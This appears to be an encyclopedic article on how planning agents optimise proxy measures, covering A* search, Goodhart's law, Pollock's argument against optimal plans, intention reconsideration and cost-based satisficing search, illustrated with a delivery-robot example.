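# Proxy metrics and bounded optimality in planning agents

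## Plans, costs, true objectives and proxies

In artificial intelligence, a planning agent is a system, such as a route finder or chess program, that uses a model of the effects of possible courses of action to compare them before it acts. To compare plans, the agent needs to score each one, but the score seldom captures everything its designer or user wants. The true objective is what they want, whether or not anyone has written it down, and the proxy is the measure the agent optimises instead. Research on proxy metrics examines what goes wrong when the two differ and the agent searches hard. An agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. Research on bounded optimality starts from the fact that comparing plans takes time and memory.

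Suppose a delivery robot in an office complex plans its routes by estimated travel time, but its owner wants parcels to arrive on time and undamaged.

### States, actions and plans

*3.2 State Spaces* in Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023) defines a state as containing all the information an agent needs to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether it has reached its goal. For the robot, that might be its location, the parcels it is carrying and the locations of the other parcels. An action turns one state into another. For example, the robot can move to a neighbouring place, pick up a parcel or put one down. A goal is a test that a state passes or fails, such as "the parcel is at the customer's office". Many states can pass this test, because the robot's final location doesn't matter.

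A plan is a sequence of actions. Each action has a cost, measured here in minutes, and the plan's cost is the sum of these. A plan is globally optimal if no other available plan does better on the given measure. A delivery route can therefore be globally optimal in minutes and still ruin every parcel.

This formulation assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that each action has a known, certain effect. Someone must also decide what the state includes. The textbook's delivery example leaves out the battery level, the colour of the floor and whether the parcels are fragile or damaged, and *3.2 State Spaces* notes that leaving out a detail implies it is irrelevant to the problem. That is reasonable for the colour of the floor, but the robot's owner would object to treating fragility or damage as irrelevant.

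### How A* finds the cheapest plan

States and actions form a graph, with states as points and actions as the arcs between them, so planning becomes a search for a path. Listing every path is impractical for all but small problems, because three choices at each of ten steps already give 59,049 sequences. A search algorithm therefore builds partial plans from the start and decides which one to extend next using an evaluation function, which assigns a number to each partial plan.

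The classic method is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced. Its evaluation function is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far to state n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their illustration was a road map, with the airline distance to the destination as h, because no road can be shorter than a straight line. For a planner that counts minutes, *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, from the same textbook, suggests the straight-line distance divided by the top speed.

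Suppose the robot starts at a depot and can head for the office through a corridor, a cobbled yard or a car park.

| First stop | Minutes so far (g) | Estimated minutes to go (h) | f | Actual minutes to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Yard | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Car park | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7 |

A* extends the corridor first, because it has the lowest f, 7, and finds a complete route of 3 + 8 = 11 minutes. The yard has an f of 8, so a route through it could still take less than 11 minutes. A* therefore extends the yard next and finds a route of 4 + 5 = 9 minutes. Nothing left on the list has an f below 9, so A* returns the yard route. It never explores beyond the car park, because no route that way can take less than 12 minutes.

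The reasoning holds because every h in the table is at or below the actual remaining cost. A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost is called admissible. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a lowest-cost path if any path exists, provided that each state has a finite number of actions and every action costs more than some fixed positive amount. To see why, suppose A* is about to return a path that costs more than the best one. Some partial plan along the best path must still be on the list, and its f is at most the cost of the best path. Its f is therefore lower than the cost of the worse path, so A* would have extended that partial plan first.

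If h overestimates, A* is no longer guaranteed to find the best route. For example, if the robot's software set h to 9 at the yard, f there would be 13, and A* would return the slower corridor route, which takes 11 minutes. Setting h = 0 everywhere is admissible but gives the search no guidance. Among admissible heuristics, higher estimates generally mean less searching, because A* must extend every partial plan whose f is below the cost of the best route.

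A* searched all the way to the office, but not every agent looks that far ahead. An agent's horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead when it compares plans. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, an earlier part of the textbook, distinguishes planners that look a fixed number of stages ahead from planners whose horizon is finite but not set in advance. It calls an agent that looks only one step ahead greedy or myopic. A myopic robot would set off down the corridor because 3 minutes is less than 4.

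### Uncertain outcomes and expected utility

Minutes add up neatly only if the robot knows how long everything takes. When a plan can turn out in several ways, the usual approach is to give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and to weight it by its probability. The expected utility of a plan π is

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o),

with the sum running over the possible outcomes o.

Suppose the owner assigns a utility of 10 to a parcel that arrives whole and on time, 6 to one that arrives whole but late, and 0 to a broken one. On the yard route, 78% of parcels arrive whole and on time, 2% arrive whole but late, and the cobbles break the other 20%. The expected utility is 0.78 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 7.92. On the corridor route, the corresponding figures are 94%, 5% and 1%, so the expected utility is 0.94 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.7. The owner should therefore prefer the corridor, but A* chose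 the yard even though it ran correctly.

The mathematics does not require U to match the true objective. A designer can leave breakage out of a utility function as easily as out of a cost function. Maximising expected utility then weights outcomes by their probability but still ignores breakage.

### Three gaps between the score and the true objective

The robot has trouble with the cobbles because its measure has no term for damage. A broken parcel and an intact one score the same. Better timing data or a better search would not fix this. Someone has to change the measure or keep the robot away from plans where the missing term matters.

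Noise is a separate problem that arises even when the measure is exactly right. If the robot has timed each route only once or twice, picking the lowest estimate favours routes whose estimates happen to be too low. Suppose ten routes all truly take 10 minutes, and the estimates follow a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of one minute. The lowest of the ten estimates will then be about 8.5 minutes on average. The robot is no worse off taking that route than any other, but it will underestimate the trip by about a minute and a half on average. Timing each route more often reduces this error.

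More timings do not help when the robot's model of the world is wrong. Its map may show the yard gate as open all day when a guard locks it at noon. Every morning run confirms the estimate of 9 minutes, but the afternoon plan still leads to a locked gate. The robot uses a sound measure and calculates correctly, but it applies them to a wrong prediction. The practical remedy is to watch what happens and plan again.

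Any of these gaps is a misspecification, a difference between the proxy and the true objective that can change which plan the agent chooses. The difference matters only if it does change the choice. If the smooth corridor had also been the quickest route, the agent would have taken it anyway, so leaving damage out of the score would have done the owner no harm and nobody would have noticed the omission.

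### Goodhart's law

A proxy often looks good until an agent starts to optimise it. Before the robot arrived, human couriers delivered the parcels. They avoided the cobbles out of habit, so almost all their parcels survived, and a quick delivery was nearly always a good one. An owner reading those records would reasonably conclude that delivery time was a good measure of service. The robot then searches for the fastest route and finds one over the cobbles, which the couriers never took.

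In 1975, writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also give the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version of 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The link between speed and good service was likewise real but depended on the couriers.

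*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats Goodhart's law as an effect that amplifies misspecification. Optimisation pressure causes this amplification. It is how strongly the proxy drives the choice of plan, and it can increase with the number of plans the agent compares.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang formalise Goodhart's law by writing M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They keep only the top fraction α of options as ranked by M, and ask whether M and G remain correlated among those options as α shrinks. The answer depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If G and ξ are independent and both follow bell curves, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are much more common than that, and more common than very large values of G, the correlation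 can turn negative, so that increasing M further lowers G. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. As a rough threshold for such heavy-tailed discrepancies, they estimate that a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may not justify selecting a fraction smaller than the top 14%.

Those results mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and add a benign case, in which the correlation fades while the goal keeps rising. It occurs when the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. If the two are independent and the discrepancy has a quarter of the goal's variance, their formula implies that the expected goal rises by about 0.8 for each further unit of M. In another of their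 examples, where heavy-tailed discrepancies accompany low values of the goal, optimising M drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Strathern's sentence is true in both examples, but people should stop optimising M only in the second.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can measure how far an optimising agent has moved from ordinary behaviour, such as the couriers' habits. For two probability distributions over plans, P and Q, the divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(π)/Q(π)) over plans π drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as P favours plans that are rare under Q. If couriers crossed the yard once in a hundred trips and the robot always does, the robot's divergence from the couriers is ln 100, or about 4.6. The KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

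### Two ways to fail

In the cobbled yard example, the search succeeds at the wrong thing. The robot can also fail with a perfect measure if searching takes more time than it saves. A* had a complete 11-minute plan after searching beyond the corridor, and searching beyond the yard as well saved 2 minutes of driving. That extra step is worthwhile if it takes a millisecond of computing, but if it takes 3 minutes, the parcel arrives a minute later than if the robot had left with the first plan. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes an agent that spends 10 minutes working out what would have been the best thing to do 10 minutes ago.

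In the lecture slides *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Ruml calls optimal search provably impractical for large problems and lists other aims: the lowest-cost plan that can be found before a deadline, the earliest arrival, counting planning time, or the best value of a function that combines the plan's cost with the time spent finding it. An agent might also satisfice by accepting the first plan that meets a set standard, such as arrival within 12 minutes.

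The two failures need different fixes, and fixing one can make the other worse. A faster processor makes the extra planning step worthwhile and sends the robot over the cobbles sooner. A robot that stops planning early takes the corridor and delivers the parcel intact, as does the robot whose faulty heuristic made the yard look worse than it was, but only because of this map's layout. If the cobbles were in the corridor instead, the robot that stops planning early would break its parcels.

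## Whether a best plan exists for an agent in an open world

The delivery robot could find a globally optimal plan because every route did the same job and the map contained all of them. But the philosopher John Pollock argued in *Against Optimality* (2006) that an agent with many goals and an open-ended range of things to do usually has no best plan, even when its measure is right. His main example is a planetary rover exploring largely unknown ground.

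### Why the agent must choose between plans

Classical decision theory tells an agent to compare alternative actions and perform one with the highest expected value (also called expected utility). Pollock objects that the value of an action depends on what else the agent does. Suppose a delivery vehicle with a low battery would do best to recharge before delivering a package. If it chooses a cheap charging station across town, where other jobs will keep it all afternoon, it may do better to deliver the package first.

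Actions can also interact. Pollock imagines an agent that must move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit in the truck, but carrying them together may damage the springs. He gives no figures, so suppose that delivering the gold is worth 100 and the silver 60, that each trip costs 10, and that overloading the truck brings a 20% risk of damage costing 200.

| Choice | Expected value |
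|---|---|
| Gold only | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Silver only | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Both on one trip | 160 − 10 − 0.2 × 200 = 110 |
| Gold on one trip, silver on another | 90 + 50 = 140 |

An agent that compares only single trips will overload the truck, because 110 is more than 90 or 50. Making two trips is better, but neither of those trips would be the best choice on its own. The agent should take the gold alone only because it will come back for the silver. Pollock concludes that agents should choose between plans, which are groups of actions, and that an action is rational when it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

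A defender of the classical theory could count "make two trips" as a single action, or have the agent predict the silver trip when it works out the value of the gold trip. Either way, the agent is still evaluating a plan.

### Why those plans have to be small

A rover's planning problem changes as its beliefs and goals change. It may discover that sand of a certain colour is loose and powdery, and so reject a route it would have accepted yesterday. It may also see a sandstorm coming and acquire the goal of finding shelter. Pollock argues that a permanent goal of always avoiding sandstorms could not replace this one. Getting caught in a single storm would make the permanent goal unattainable for ever, yet the rover should still shelter from the next storm.

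The rover cannot redo all its planning every time it learns something or acquires a goal, so it must make what Pollock calls local plans, which are limited in scope and serve separate goals. The question is then how it should choose between them.

### Which plans compete

An agent needs to choose between two plans only if they compete. Two plans compete strongly if carrying out one makes the other impossible, but plans can also compete when the agent could carry out both. In Pollock's example, an office robot has to copy a document and deliver the copy to either of two offices. It could visit both, but the second visit would be wasted. Pollock therefore says that two plans compete weakly if merging them gives a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of the originals.

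Suppose delivering a copy is worth 10, and the trip to office 1 subtracts 2 from that value while the trip to office 2 subtracts 3. The plan for office 1 is then worth 8 and the plan for office 2 is worth 7. Doing both is worth 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, because the second copy adds no value. Since 5 is less than 8, the plans compete weakly.

Weak competition is not transitive. If one plan competes with a second, and the second with a third, the first need not compete with the third. Pollock's example is a wedding at which the planner wants something borrowed and something blue, but not two of either. The candidates might be a borrowed necklace, a borrowed blue shawl and a blue ribbon. The necklace competes with the shawl because both are borrowed, and the shawl competes with the ribbon because both are blue. The necklace and the ribbon do not compete, and the planner may well want both.

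Classical decision theory assumes that an agent chooses exactly one option from a set of alternatives. Weak competition doesn't guarantee such a set, because the plans that compete with a given plan might all be adopted together. Pollock therefore replaces the classical rule with one under which an agent should adopt a plan if and only if no weak competitor has a higher expected value.

### The reversal argument

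Almost no local plan passes that test. The office 1 plan is worth 8 and the office 2 plan is worth 7. But the robot could deliver to office 2 and then recharge its battery. If recharging adds a net 5, this longer plan is worth 12. It still competes with the office 1 plan, because merging the two would again include a useless delivery, and it has the higher expected value. So the robot should not adopt the office 1 plan. It should not adopt the longer office 2 plan either, because delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 13.

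If the robot can also collect the post, at a net value of 4, the ranking reverses again.

| Plan | Expected value | A competitor that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 8 | Office 2 and recharge (12) |
| Office 2 and recharge | 12 | Office 1 and recharge (13) |
| Office 1 and recharge | 13 | Office 2, recharge and post (16) |
| Office 2, recharge and post | 16 | Office 1, recharge and post (17) |

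In general, if plan P1 beats plan P2, the agent can look for a plan P3 that serves some unrelated goal and add it to P2. If the values add up, the ranking reverses when EV(P3) is greater than EV(P1) − EV(P2). Here the gap is only 1, so almost any useful errand is enough. If the agent can always find such an errand, every local plan has a better competitor, and under the rule the agent may not adopt any plan. Pollock calls this result absurd and rejects the rule.

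Pollock rejects the objection that recharging should not count because it has nothing to do with the delivery. He points out that the two-trip plan for the truck also joins plans with separate goals, so banning such mergers would bring back the overloaded truck. His reply works against a complete ban, but not against the weaker requirement that both plans in a comparison include the same extras. Office 1 wins by 13 to 12 if the robot recharges in both cases, and by 8 to 7 if it recharges in neither. The robot therefore has a good reason to prefer office 1. Pollock's argument defeats only the idea that it must first show that office 1 beats every competing plan, however long.

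The argument also depends on the robot never running out of useful errands. If delivering, recharging and collecting the post were the only useful things it could ever do, no plan would be better than the one worth 17, and the chain would end there.

### A plan for the agent's whole future

That suggests an objection based on universal plans, which prescribe what the agent should do in every situation for the rest of its existence. Nobody can add another errand to such a plan, and an agent cannot follow two different universal plans, because they prescribe different actions in at least one situation. If the agent faces finitely many situations, actions and time steps, it has finitely many universal plans, so at least one must have the highest expected value, and the reversal argument does not apply to it.

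Pollock grants that universal plans seem comparable, but argues that no real agent could construct one. An agent that notices only 300 yes-or-no properties of its surroundings can distinguish 2<sup>300</sup> situations, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, and would need an optimal action for each. He compares this with the estimated 10<sup>78</sup> elementary particles in the universe.

He gives a similar answer to people who favour Markov decision processes. In this standard model, an agent moves between states with known probabilities and looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. If the model covers the whole world, the policy is a universal plan and is unattainable. If the model covers one isolated problem, the policy may be optimal for that problem, but it may not be part of the optimal policy for a larger problem that contains the first.

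Counting situations exaggerates the difficulty, however, because a policy can cover an enormous number of them with a single rule, such as "recharge when the battery falls below a fifth." Pollock admits that general rules could shorten a universal plan, but he finds it preposterous to think they could shorten it enough for the real world.

In one of Pollock's own examples, a plan with a short description solves a very large problem. A table holds 300 blocks, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each block removed earns $100, and each push costs $2. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. A push works only one time in ten on a greasy block and always works on the others. The agent has 300 chances to push, and between pushes it may pay $1 to see which blocks remain. There are 2<sup>600</sup>, or about 10<sup>180</sup>, possible arrangements. He reports that everyone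 he asked quickly found the optimal plan, which is to push each button once and never look. None of the decision-theoretic planners he had surveyed a few years earlier could solve the problem, and most could not represent it.

A short calculation confirms the answer people gave. The first push on a block succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53 on average. If it fails, the block must be greasy, and a second push is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. With 300 pushes and 300 fresh blocks, the agent should therefore push each block once and spend no money on looking, which earns $15,900 on average. Pollock's explanation is that the agent needs to consider only the states its chosen plan might lead to. The example supports his case against listing every state, but it also shows that an enormous number of states does not by itself make the best plan impossible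 to find.

Another defence of universal plans is that a theory of rationality describes ideal agents, so if real agents fall short, the fault is theirs and not the theory's. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, answers that he wants a theory of how real agents should decide, and that such a theory cannot require the impossible. That is a good reason not to tell a rover to find the optimal universal plan, but it does not prove that no such plan exists. An ideal can also be useful even if nobody can reach it. For example, a chess program can grade a player's moves against a standard that the player could never match.

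The strongest reason to doubt that an optimal plan exists in an open world comes from an argument Pollock uses mainly to support local plans. A universal plan is optimal relative to a list of properties, actions and goals. If a rover's list does not include the looseness of sand, its best universal plan may change once it learns to recognise loose sand. Its designers could define a larger model that includes everything the rover might ever learn, but they would have to know all of that in advance.

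Pollock does not object to optimising when the problem is fixed from the start, provided that either local plans for different goals do not affect each other or complete plans are short and involve few actions and states. He thinks a mail-delivery robot might meet these conditions. The robot choosing between a corridor and a cobbled yard certainly meets them.

### Locally global planning

Pollock's replacement is locally global planning, outlined earlier in the workshop paper *Locally Global Planning* (Pollock, 2000). The agent merges all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into one master plan. Unlike a universal plan, a master plan covers only the circumstances the agent has already planned for. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan with 300 instructions, whereas a universal plan for the same 300 conditions could need 2<sup>300</sup>.

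The agent judges a local plan P by the difference it makes to the master plan M. This is its marginal expected value:

MEV(P, M) = EV(M + P) − EV(M).

Pollock gives two reasons why an agent should not simply adopt any plan whose marginal expected value is positive. First, the agent may have to drop an old plan as it adopts a new one. A robot truck that has planned a fuel stop and then hears of a cheaper station gains nothing by adding a second stop, because it can fill its tank only once. Second, the agent may need to adopt several plans together. If the gold-and-silver truck has already planned the overloaded trip, worth 110, replacing it with the gold trip alone lowers the total to 90. The truck gains only by replacing it with both separate trips, which raises the total to 140.

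The final version therefore applies to changes. A change C may delete several local plans and add several others, and MΔC is the master plan that results. An agent is rational to make the change if and only if its marginal expected value is positive:

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M) > 0.

Suppose the office robot starts with no plans and first thinks of delivering to office 2. Adopting that plan raises the value of its master plan from 0 to 7, and adding the recharge raises it to 12. Then the robot thinks of delivering to office 1. Adding that delivery would lower the total to 10, but replacing the office 2 delivery with it raises the total to 13, so the robot makes the swap. The recharge is in the master plan before and after the swap, so it cannot change the outcome of the comparison.

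Pollock argues that an agent may keep finding better master plans without limit, and that even if a best one existed, the agent could not know it had found it until it finished all its reasoning, which in general never happens. In *Thinking about Acting*, he describes the aim as finding good master plans and improving them as better ones come along. Unlike a satisficing agent, which stops looking once a plan meets its standard, Pollock's agent accepts any plan better than doing nothing but replaces it when it finds a better one.

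Taken literally, the principle is too permissive. Suppose the robot has worked out both delivery plans and must leave now. Each is better than doing nothing, so the principle permits either, and a robot that sets off for office 2 loses a point it knew how to get. Pollock writes that the better of two local plans is the one that adds more value, but his final formula does not require the agent to choose it. A simple repair is to have the agent make the best change it has thought of so far. The agent would then be optimising only over a short list of changes, which always has a best member, so the reversal argument is not a problem.

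The principle also does not specify which changes the agent should consider or how it can evaluate them with little computation, since a new plan could in theory affect every plan already adopted. Pollock suggests that the agent assume the values of separate plans add up unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. It would then look for plans that interfere with each other and repair them, for example by changing the order of the steps. He had not built such a planner and wrote that it remained to be seen whether a program could find the interference efficiently. The principle also does not count time spent thinking as a loss, whereas the statistician I. J. Good's "type II rationality" does.

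The published reply *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* criticises Pollock's general model of reasoning as solipsistic and egoistic, but judges it superior to one that Michael Bratman had developed from beliefs, desires and intentions. These criticisms do not bear on whether optimal plans exist, but Bratman's model offers a way to decide which changes an agent should consider.

### How adopted plans limit reconsideration

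An agent that reconsiders everything whenever a new option appears will spend its time deliberating while the world changes. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes that an agent should use the plans it has already adopted to reduce how much it still has to think.

A plan limits what an agent has to consider in two ways. First, it gives the agent a definite problem to work on. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today can think about whether to borrow or buy it, without weighing every other way to spend the day. Second, it rules out options that conflict with it. For both purposes, the plan should be stable, so that the agent does not keep reconsidering it, and partial, so that details can be settled later. Leaving details open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy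 a book with cash, but not with a plan just to buy the book, since one could use a card.

In their design, a compatibility filter checks each new option against the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates about options that fit and normally drops the rest. A filter override picks out conflicting options that are important enough to deliberate about anyway. Both checks must take much less computation than deliberation, or they would save nothing.

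Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders a plan because of a conflicting option and bold when it does not. In their example, Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty display and brings a new tube with her.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
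| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain is less than the cost of deliberating |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, she ends up with her original plan |
| A spare tube, worse than hers | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better, when comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, when comparing them would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

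In the last case Rosie does not carry out the best repair, but she has done nothing wrong, because deliberating and switching would have left her worse off overall. No design can always get these cases right. If an agent deliberated about a conflicting option only when the deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and accept the option. Making the override less sensitive avoids wasted deliberation but misses more good opportunities, and making it more sensitive does the opposite.

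The same filter would change what the office robot does. Once the robot has adopted the office 2 plan, it considers recharging because that passes the filter. It drops office 1, which conflicts with the plan, unless the override responds. Under Pollock's principle, switching to office 1 is rational because it gains 1. If comparing the two offices loses more than that, the filter leaves the robot better off. The two accounts are fairly compatible because Pollock's principle determines whether a change improves the master plan, and the filter determines whether the agent should spend time finding out.

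Researchers have tested the idea in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Cariani reviews these experiments in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Pollack and Ringuette triggered the override when a new hole was worth a set number of points more than the current target. Kinny and Georgeff instead varied how often the agent reconsidered its plan. Agents that never reconsidered before finishing a task did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. How firmly an agent should hold to its plans therefore depends on its environment.

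Cariani objects that comparing points suits only some tasks. Suppose an agent with 95 points wants to reach 100 as soon as possible and is heading for a distant hole worth 20. If a hole worth 5 opens beside it, the agent should switch, but the override rejects the switch because 5 is less than 20. Comparing the overall desirability of the two options would solve this, but it would take nearly as much effort as full deliberation. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. In this example, it could check the distance to the hole.

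Designers of agents built on language models face the same choice about commitment. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two strategies for agents that cannot see their whole environment. A conservative agent uses only facts it has observed or been told, plans as far as an intermediate goal, such as entering an unexplored room, then plans again. An aggressive agent fills the gaps with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) adds that a task written in an agent's records does not work as an intention in Bratman's sense unless the system also records why the commitment still holds and what would justify suspending or abandoning it.

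## How ordering a search by cost can delay finding a good plan

The order in which an agent searches can decide whether it finds a plan in time. In *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*, Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011) argue against exploring the lowest-cost partial plans first, as A* does, when some actions cost far more than others, even if the agent wants a low-cost plan.

The argument concerns satisficing planners, which may return a plan without proving that it has the lowest cost. Many keep searching for better plans until time runs out.

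### Discovering a plan and proving it optimal

Before A* returns a plan, it must find the plan and prove that no lower-cost plan exists. An agent with a deadline may not need the proof.

Cushing and colleagues imagine a problem whose two best plans have 10 actions and 1,000 actions, where the longer plan may have the lower cost. If the agent has b choices at each step, a search that tries short plans first will find the 10-action plan after about b<sup>10</sup> sequences. Proving that this plan has the lowest cost takes far longer, because in general the search can rule out the 1,000-action plan only by finding it, which can take about b<sup>1000</sup> sequences. With two choices per step, these numbers are 1,024 and roughly 10<sup>301</sup>. A search ordered by cost can need the larger number even to find its first plan, so it can leave the agent with no plan when the 10-action plan would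 have been good enough.

The long plan can compete with the short one on cost only if its actions are very cheap. If every action cost at least $1 and the short plan cost $50, no plan with 1,000 actions could cost less. The size of the delay therefore depends on how much action costs vary.

### Epsilon-cost traps

Cushing and colleagues measure this variation with ε (epsilon), the smallest action cost divided by the largest. If boarding a plane costs 1 and flying it costs 10,000, ε is 0.0001. If all actions cost the same, ε is 1.

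Dividing every cost by the largest gives the highest-cost action a cost of 1 and the lowest-cost action a cost of ε. A plan made of d of the highest-cost actions then costs d. Before a search ordered by cost reaches this plan, it must extend every partial plan that costs less than d, and such a partial plan can contain almost d/ε of the lowest-cost actions. With b choices at each step, the search may have to go through about b<sup>d/ε</sup> sequences, a number that grows quickly as ε shrinks, while a search ordered by length needs about b<sup>d</sup>. This is a worst case, in which low-cost actions are always available, they keep leading to new states, and no heuristic steers the search away from them.

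The simplest example is a counter with k binary digits, which an agent can raise or lower by 1. It starts at 0 and wraps round, so lowering it from 0 gives 2<sup>k</sup> − 1. Each step costs 1, except that wrapping round costs 2<sup>k−1</sup>. The goal is to reach 2<sup>k</sup> − 2, which is 1,048,574 when k = 20. The agent then has two sensible plans.

| Plan | Actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep raising the counter | 1,048,574 | 1,048,574 |
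| Lower it twice | 2 | 524,288 + 1 = 524,289 |

Lowering the counter twice is both the shortest and the lowest-cost plan. But the first step down costs 524,288 and the first step up costs 1, so a search ordered by cost goes up first. The second step up brings the total to only 2, so the search keeps going up and passes half a million before it returns to the step down. It extends 524,290 states in all, whereas a search ordered by length extends only 0 and the two numbers next to it. Each extra digit doubles the work of the search by cost without adding any to the search by length.

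The search by length finds its plan sooner, but to prove that no plan has a lower cost, it must also count upwards until the cost reaches 524,289.

Many practical problems contain a huge number of short, low-cost detours, which can delay a search by cost. Suppose an agent always has two actions that cost 1 and two that cost 0.1, and the plan it needs uses two of each kind, for a total cost of 2.2. There are only 85 partial plans with fewer than four actions and 256 plans with exactly four, so a search by length finds the right plan quickly. A search by cost must first extend every partial plan that costs less than 2.2. There are about 4.3 million of these, and almost 98% of them consist entirely of low-cost actions.

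In general, with x high-cost actions and y low-cost ones available at every step, Cushing and colleagues estimate that a search by cost considers about (x + y<sup>1/ε</sup>)<sup>C</sup> possibilities before it covers all plans of cost C. A search by length considers about (x + y)<sup>d</sup> before it covers all plans of d actions. Searching by length compares favourably if good plans need a substantial proportion of high-cost actions, ε is small, and different sequences rarely lead to the same state.

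### Why a heuristic may not help

The searches in these examples use no heuristic. A perfect heuristic would lead the agent straight to the goal, but Wilt and Ruml (2011) show in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* that a single error in the heuristic can cause the same delay.

Suppose the heuristic underestimates the remaining cost at some state by e, and the agent can always take actions that cost δ. Each of these actions adds δ to the cost so far. In many problems, including those with a consistent heuristic and actions that can all be reversed at the same cost, the heuristic can also rise by at most δ. A*'s evaluation function therefore rises by at most 2δ per step, and the search may have to go e/(2δ) steps deep before the mistaken region stops looking attractive. This means searching about b<sup>e/(2δ)</sup> extra states, where b is the branching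 factor. The number can be large when a problem has both high-cost actions, which make a large e possible, and low-cost actions, which make δ small.

Wilt and Ruml demonstrate this on a sliding-tile puzzle in which tiles 14 and 15 have swapped places. One of them has to move out of the way, which the heuristic does not account for. When every move costs 1, A* expands 76,599 states. When moving a tile costs the number on it, A* expands 482,948. When the cost is the square of that number, A* expands about 3.6 million without finishing.

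Wide variation in cost does not always delay finding a good plan. Searches guided by cost did well in a grid where the cost of a move depended on the row. Neighbouring cells cost almost the same, and many paths led to the same cell, so the search could not get stuck in a large low-cost region.

### Experiments with LAMA and SapaReplan

LAMA is a satisficing planner that won its track at the 2008 International Planning Competition. It first runs a greedy search, which extends whichever state looks closest to the goal. It then runs a series of weighted A* searches, which multiply the heuristic by a weight and so favour states that look close to the goal. LAMA lowers the weight each time, so cost has more influence on later searches. It also uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true during every valid plan.

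In *The LAMA Planner*, Richter and Westphal (2014) tested how the planner's heuristics should treat costs. They ran six versions of the planner on the competition's 270 tasks, for 30 minutes per task. A planner's score on a task is the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own plan, or 0 if it finds none.

| What the heuristics estimate | Score without landmarks | Tasks solved | Score with landmarks | Tasks solved |
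|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 220 | 254 | 229 | 254 |
| Cost | 194 | 224 | 217 | 249 |
| Both added together | 201 | 223 | 227 | 252 |

Although the scoring rewards low-cost plans, the versions whose heuristics ignored cost scored highest, mainly because they solved more tasks. Without landmarks, the version guided by cost found first plans that cost 12% less on average than those of the version that ignored cost, on tasks that both solved, but after repeated searches the difference was only 1%. In a set of 30 tasks about moving passengers between floors by lift, the version guided by cost solved 15 and the version guided by the number of actions solved all 30. On the 15 tasks that both solved, the cost-guided version's plans cost 51% more on average.

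Cushing and colleagues made a different change to LAMA to produce LAMA-size, which looks for the lowest-cost way to finish but counts the actions in it instead of adding up their costs. They tested it on a travel problem in which flights cost 7,000 or 10,000 and boarding or leaving a plane costs 1. With eight passengers, five cities and four planes, there are about 43 million ways to place the passengers for each arrangement of the planes. If the heuristic misses one necessary flight, a search by cost may move passengers on and off planes about 5,000 times before it tries that flight.

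| Problem | LAMA | LAMA-size |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Lifts | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |

With more than about eight passengers, LAMA finished only its first, greedy search, while LAMA-size found the same first plan and then improved it. With four passengers, both planners could prove that their plan had the lowest possible cost, and they took similar times, about 12 minutes for LAMA-size and 14.5 for LAMA. Cushing and colleagues chose woodworking as a likely exception because its costs vary less, and LAMA did do better there.

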